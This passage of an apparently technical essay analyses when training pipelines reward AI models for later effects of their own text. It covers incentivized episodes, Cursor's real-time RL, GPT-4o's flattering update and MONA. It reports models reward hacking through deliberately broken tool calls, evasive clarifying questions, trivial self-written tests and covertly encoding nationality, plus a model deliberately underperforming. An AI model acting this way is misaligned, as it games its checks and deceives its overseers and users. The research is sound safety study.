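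Carlsmith gives the example of a training run that lasts from 1 January to 1 July 2023. The incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, and may be much shorter, because nothing that happens after 1 July can change a gradient applied before then. By the same reasoning, L₂ lies outside the author model's incentivized episode if the developer stopped training θ₁ before anyone published x. If training continues after release, the dates no longer rule out a path.

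Rewards based on forecasts are a borderline case. A supervisor might reward an action today because it will probably bring in gold coins next week. Carlsmith excludes this case from the incentivized episode, which covers only consequences that have already occurred when the gradient is applied. The definition also excludes a grader that estimates a text's training value before any successor exists, although such a grader can push the author model in much the same direction.

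A commenter on Carlsmith's post argues that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused, and that the only limit that holds by definition is the end of training. The commenter also objects that the concept identifies which events cause the updates, but not which goals the updates favour. Developers could reward a model for signs that it cares about events after some date, perhaps by examining its internal activity. Training would then favour long-range goals even though no event after that date affected a gradient. The commenter compares this to keeping x² small by keeping x small, where the pressure on x² is indirect but no weaker.

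Nobody replied to the comment under the post, but Carlsmith already concedes part of the point in the text. He accepts that a goal reaching beyond the episode might earn more reward within it, for instance because a simpler goal leaves more capacity for the task, and that a precise definition is difficult. For scraped text, the objection mainly limits what we can conclude when there is no path. The incentivized episode is the right concept for deciding whether L₂ can change θ₁, because that is a question about causes, but whether training has produced a model that cares about its successors is a separate question.

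### Four questions to ask

1. Is anyone still training the weights that wrote the text, or a copy of them, or choosing among recipes like the one that produced them?
2. Does any number that updates or selects those weights or recipes depend on what the text later caused?
3. Does that dependence come from deliberate design, filtering, correlation or an outer loop?
4. How often does the loop repeat?

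If the answer to question 1 is no, the pipeline contains no such path. Otherwise, question 2 takes the most work to answer, because a number can depend on a text without any credit going to that text. A warm-started model's loss is one example.

A pipeline contains such a path if better consequences for the same text would make the update encourage that kind of writing more. With next-token training, a lower loss on a text usually just means a smaller correction. With a filter, a text that passes produces a gradient step and a text that fails produces none, so training reinforces writing that passes. The places to look include rewards, example weights, rules for discarding data, estimates of future reward and the scores that decide which model to release. They also include forecasts of a text's effects, even though Carlsmith's definition excludes them.

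Question 3 helps establish which consequence receives credit. A filter gives credit for survival, which may be unrelated to how well a successor predicts the text. The answer also helps identify a remedy, since resetting a shared file won't help if the path runs through a filter.

The number of repetitions limits how far a weak effect can build up. The 200 updates behind the QR code would take a century at one per model release, but six weeks at one every five hours.

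### Five common pipelines

| Pipeline | Are the author model's weights still in training? | Later effects that can earn credit | Source of the path | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch on a crawl | No | None, unless developers choose recipes by results on fresh web text | Outer loop, if any | Each model generation |
| Continued pretraining | A copy of them is | Survival through publication, crawling and filtering | Filtering | Each new version |
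| Fine-tuning on filtered model outputs | Yes, if the same model writes and learns | Acceptance by a checker or user | Filtering, often by design | Each round of sampling |
| Reinforcement learning from users' reactions | Yes, if training continues from the deployed weights | Users' reactions before the update | Design | Up to several times a day |
| Reinforcement learning with state that lasts between episodes | Yes | Rewards in later episodes, with some algorithms | Design, correlation or outer loop | Up to every update |

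The standard reply describes pretraining from scratch, where it holds up well. Continued pretraining adds the survival gradient, which is exact only at the first step and only if the inherited weights generated the text.

Fine-tuning needs a closer check because the phrase "model outputs" doesn't specify which model wrote them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that OpenAI fine-tunes its chat models on ideal responses written by people or existing models. If an older model with separate weights wrote a response, the new model learns to imitate it and the older model receives no gradient. If the model being trained wrote the response, selecting it as ideal acts as a reward.

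### Learning from users' reactions

Cursor, which makes programming tools, runs one of the fastest such loops. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users, turns their responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data is *on-policy*, meaning that the weights being trained are the ones that wrote the text.

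In a test with Composer 1.5, this training increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. The gains are small, but they came from what people did after the model had written its text. Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so the incentivized episode lasts about an hour.

A data-cleaning rule also affected what Composer learned. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example couldn't receive a negative reward. Suppose success earned 1, failure earned −1 and the chance of success was 20 percent. Attempting the task would earn −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a broken call.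 Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward.

Composer's edits also stay in a project and become input for later requests. If tidy code made next week's requests easier, a reward based on the first hour would not credit the model for that benefit. But Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background, with users returning only every few hours, so the rewards will cover later consequences. They would still not cover the loss of a future model trained on published code.

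Weights that have learned from users don't always carry over to the next version either. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. If Cursor started again from that checkpoint, anything Composer 2's weights had learned from users could have reached the new model only in some other way, such as through text or a reused training recipe.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including the use of these ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour. The separate effect of the ratings is unknown.

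This path is less direct than Cursor's. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as scoring new responses that the model writes during training, so the ratings of earlier chats probably helped predict what users would like and did not directly reward the rated answers. OpenAI also says that each update involves new post-training, so the weights that produced a popular answer may not be the ones its rating helped train.

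Users also influenced the release decision. Before launching an update, OpenAI compares versions on a small number of users and looks at their ratings and usage. Those who tried the flattering version seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so this outer loop ran far more slowly than Cursor's five-hour cycle.

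### Episodes that share a file or a website

Suppose an agent keeps a memory file from one episode to the next. Writing tidy notes lowers its reward by 0.1 in the current episode and raises it by 0.5 in the next one. Always writing them would raise its average reward by 0.4, but whether it learns to do so depends on how the training program assigns credit.

With a plain policy gradient and a separate reward for each episode, the agent learns to skip writing notes. The benefit of the previous episode's notes cancels out of the gradient on average, like any inherited reward. This is true even if the agent reads the file before acting, because the benefit cancels separately for each possible file.

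The agent can learn to write notes if the developer gives one reward for a series of transcripts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so several transcripts can belong to one episode. One transcript can also contain several episodes, for example if a model receives one reward for its work and another for checking it for mistakes.

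A less visible path can run through a *value estimate*, a learned prediction of future reward. Some training programs treat a time limit as a pause and credit the agent with the estimated value of the state it leaves behind. Tidy notes can raise that estimate, so the agent gets credit for them even though the program never adds up rewards from different episodes. Q-learning could also favour the notes through correlations in its averages, and population-based training could favour them through selection.

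On a website that many agents edit, all of them benefit from an improvement, so ranking them against one another gives no advantage to the one that made it. If an agent improves its own private memory file instead, only that agent benefits.

### A test that cuts the link

Carlsmith expects a close look at the training process to reveal many of its incentives, if not all, and also recommends experiments. The unit tests by Krueger and colleagues can serve as a model for these experiments. A learner may ignore an incentive because training hides it, but also because the learner has too little capacity, trains too briefly or is unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their environments so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive that training revealed.

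The stock phrase example could become a similar test for a small language model in continued pretraining. Each round would use 10,000 short documents, 6,000 written by people and 4,000 by the current model. People would use the phrase in a third of their documents, and the model would start at the same rate. Ordinary retraining should keep the model's rate at a third, apart from sampling noise of about half a percentage point.

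Under the logarithmic loss, the rate that minimises the model's loss on the corpus it helps to create is about 18 percent. At that rate, the model underestimates how often the phrase appears, which adds 0.024 to its loss, but the corpus is more uniform and so easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 0.050. Because the net effect is a reduction of 0.026, training through such a path would push the rate down from 33 towards 18 percent, a fall large enough to detect.

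The test needs at least three versions of the pipeline. In the linked version, each model trains on its own documents. In the cut version, several lineages exchange documents every round, as in context swapping, so any reduction in the next round's loss goes to another lineage. The third version adds a reward for lowering the next round's loss, to check that the model can learn the behaviour at all.

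| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The phrase becomes rarer in the linked version but not in the cut version | The pipeline gives credit for easier later data |
| It becomes rarer in both | A filter, the sampling method or another pressure that doesn't depend on the link |
| It becomes rarer only in the version with the added reward | The incentive is present but hidden |
| It doesn't become rarer in any version | The test is too weak to detect the path |

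If the phrase became rarer in both the linked and cut versions, the researchers could repeat the test with a filter that discards documents at random. For reinforcement learning with a memory file, the cut version would give each episode a file written by another agent. Every test would need several random seeds, because in the 2020 experiments some Q-learning agents came to cooperate and others trained in the same way did not.

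Nobody appears to have published such a test across successive rounds of language-model training. Researchers are testing finished models for related motives. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents to change its beliefs about what its graders want, then checking whether its behaviour changes to match. The results so far can't distinguish a model that pleases graders as an end in itself from one that does so to achieve something later.

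A similar experiment could teach one copy of a model that its text will train a successor, and another copy that nobody will keep the text. A difference in their writing would be evidence of a goal that gradient analysis can miss. But changing beliefs this way is unreliable. In one trial, researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that high benchmark scores would cause developers to remove some of its abilities. The model sometimes concluded that those abilities were already gone, and deliberately underperformed to match.

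### Cutting the link by design

A developer can easily remove some links by starting the next model from weights that did not generate the text, resetting files between episodes, or comparing recipes on fixed test data. But training from scratch takes more computing power, and an agent that loses its memory file may do its job less well.

Reinforcement learning is harder, because its usefulness often comes from crediting earlier actions with later results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose replacing that credit with an overseer's judgement. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first step of a task on the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

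r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA trains it on

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the step will be later. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them but failed better tests. MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the code did not affect training on the test-writing step. The measured reward was lower, but the code did better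 on held-out tests.

This is close to the comparison between linked and cut pipelines. The model wrote text that made its own later task easier, and the two versions differed only in whether later rewards reached that text. But everything happened within a two-step episode, so it doesn't show what happens when the text becomes training data for another round.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten version alone. The experiment was designed so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through tone. For one applicant, it described the same finances more negatively when the nationality was English instead of Welsh. With MONA, the decisions did not depend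 on nationality, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model make the loan decision and rewarded the rewritten application according to the result, instead of asking an overseer to judge it. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. To keep the protection, the overseer has to approve a step based on whether it looks useful, without checking whether it worked.

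MONA's main drawback is that it also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Developers can let through rewards from a few later steps, which tends to improve performance, but in a simple grid world this also made reward hacking more likely. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that returns the answers its tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems because they consider those systems' failures limited enough to handle with monitoring.

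The equivalent rule for an author model would be to score each text by an overseer's judgement at the time of writing, never by a successor's results. A grader that predicts training value could break this rule without anyone noticing. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem with using a prediction market to supply the approval. Traders might notice the hidden hints about nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hints without understanding them. Likewise, a grader fitted to past successors' losses could learn that predictable text lowers those losses, and reward an author model for writing it.
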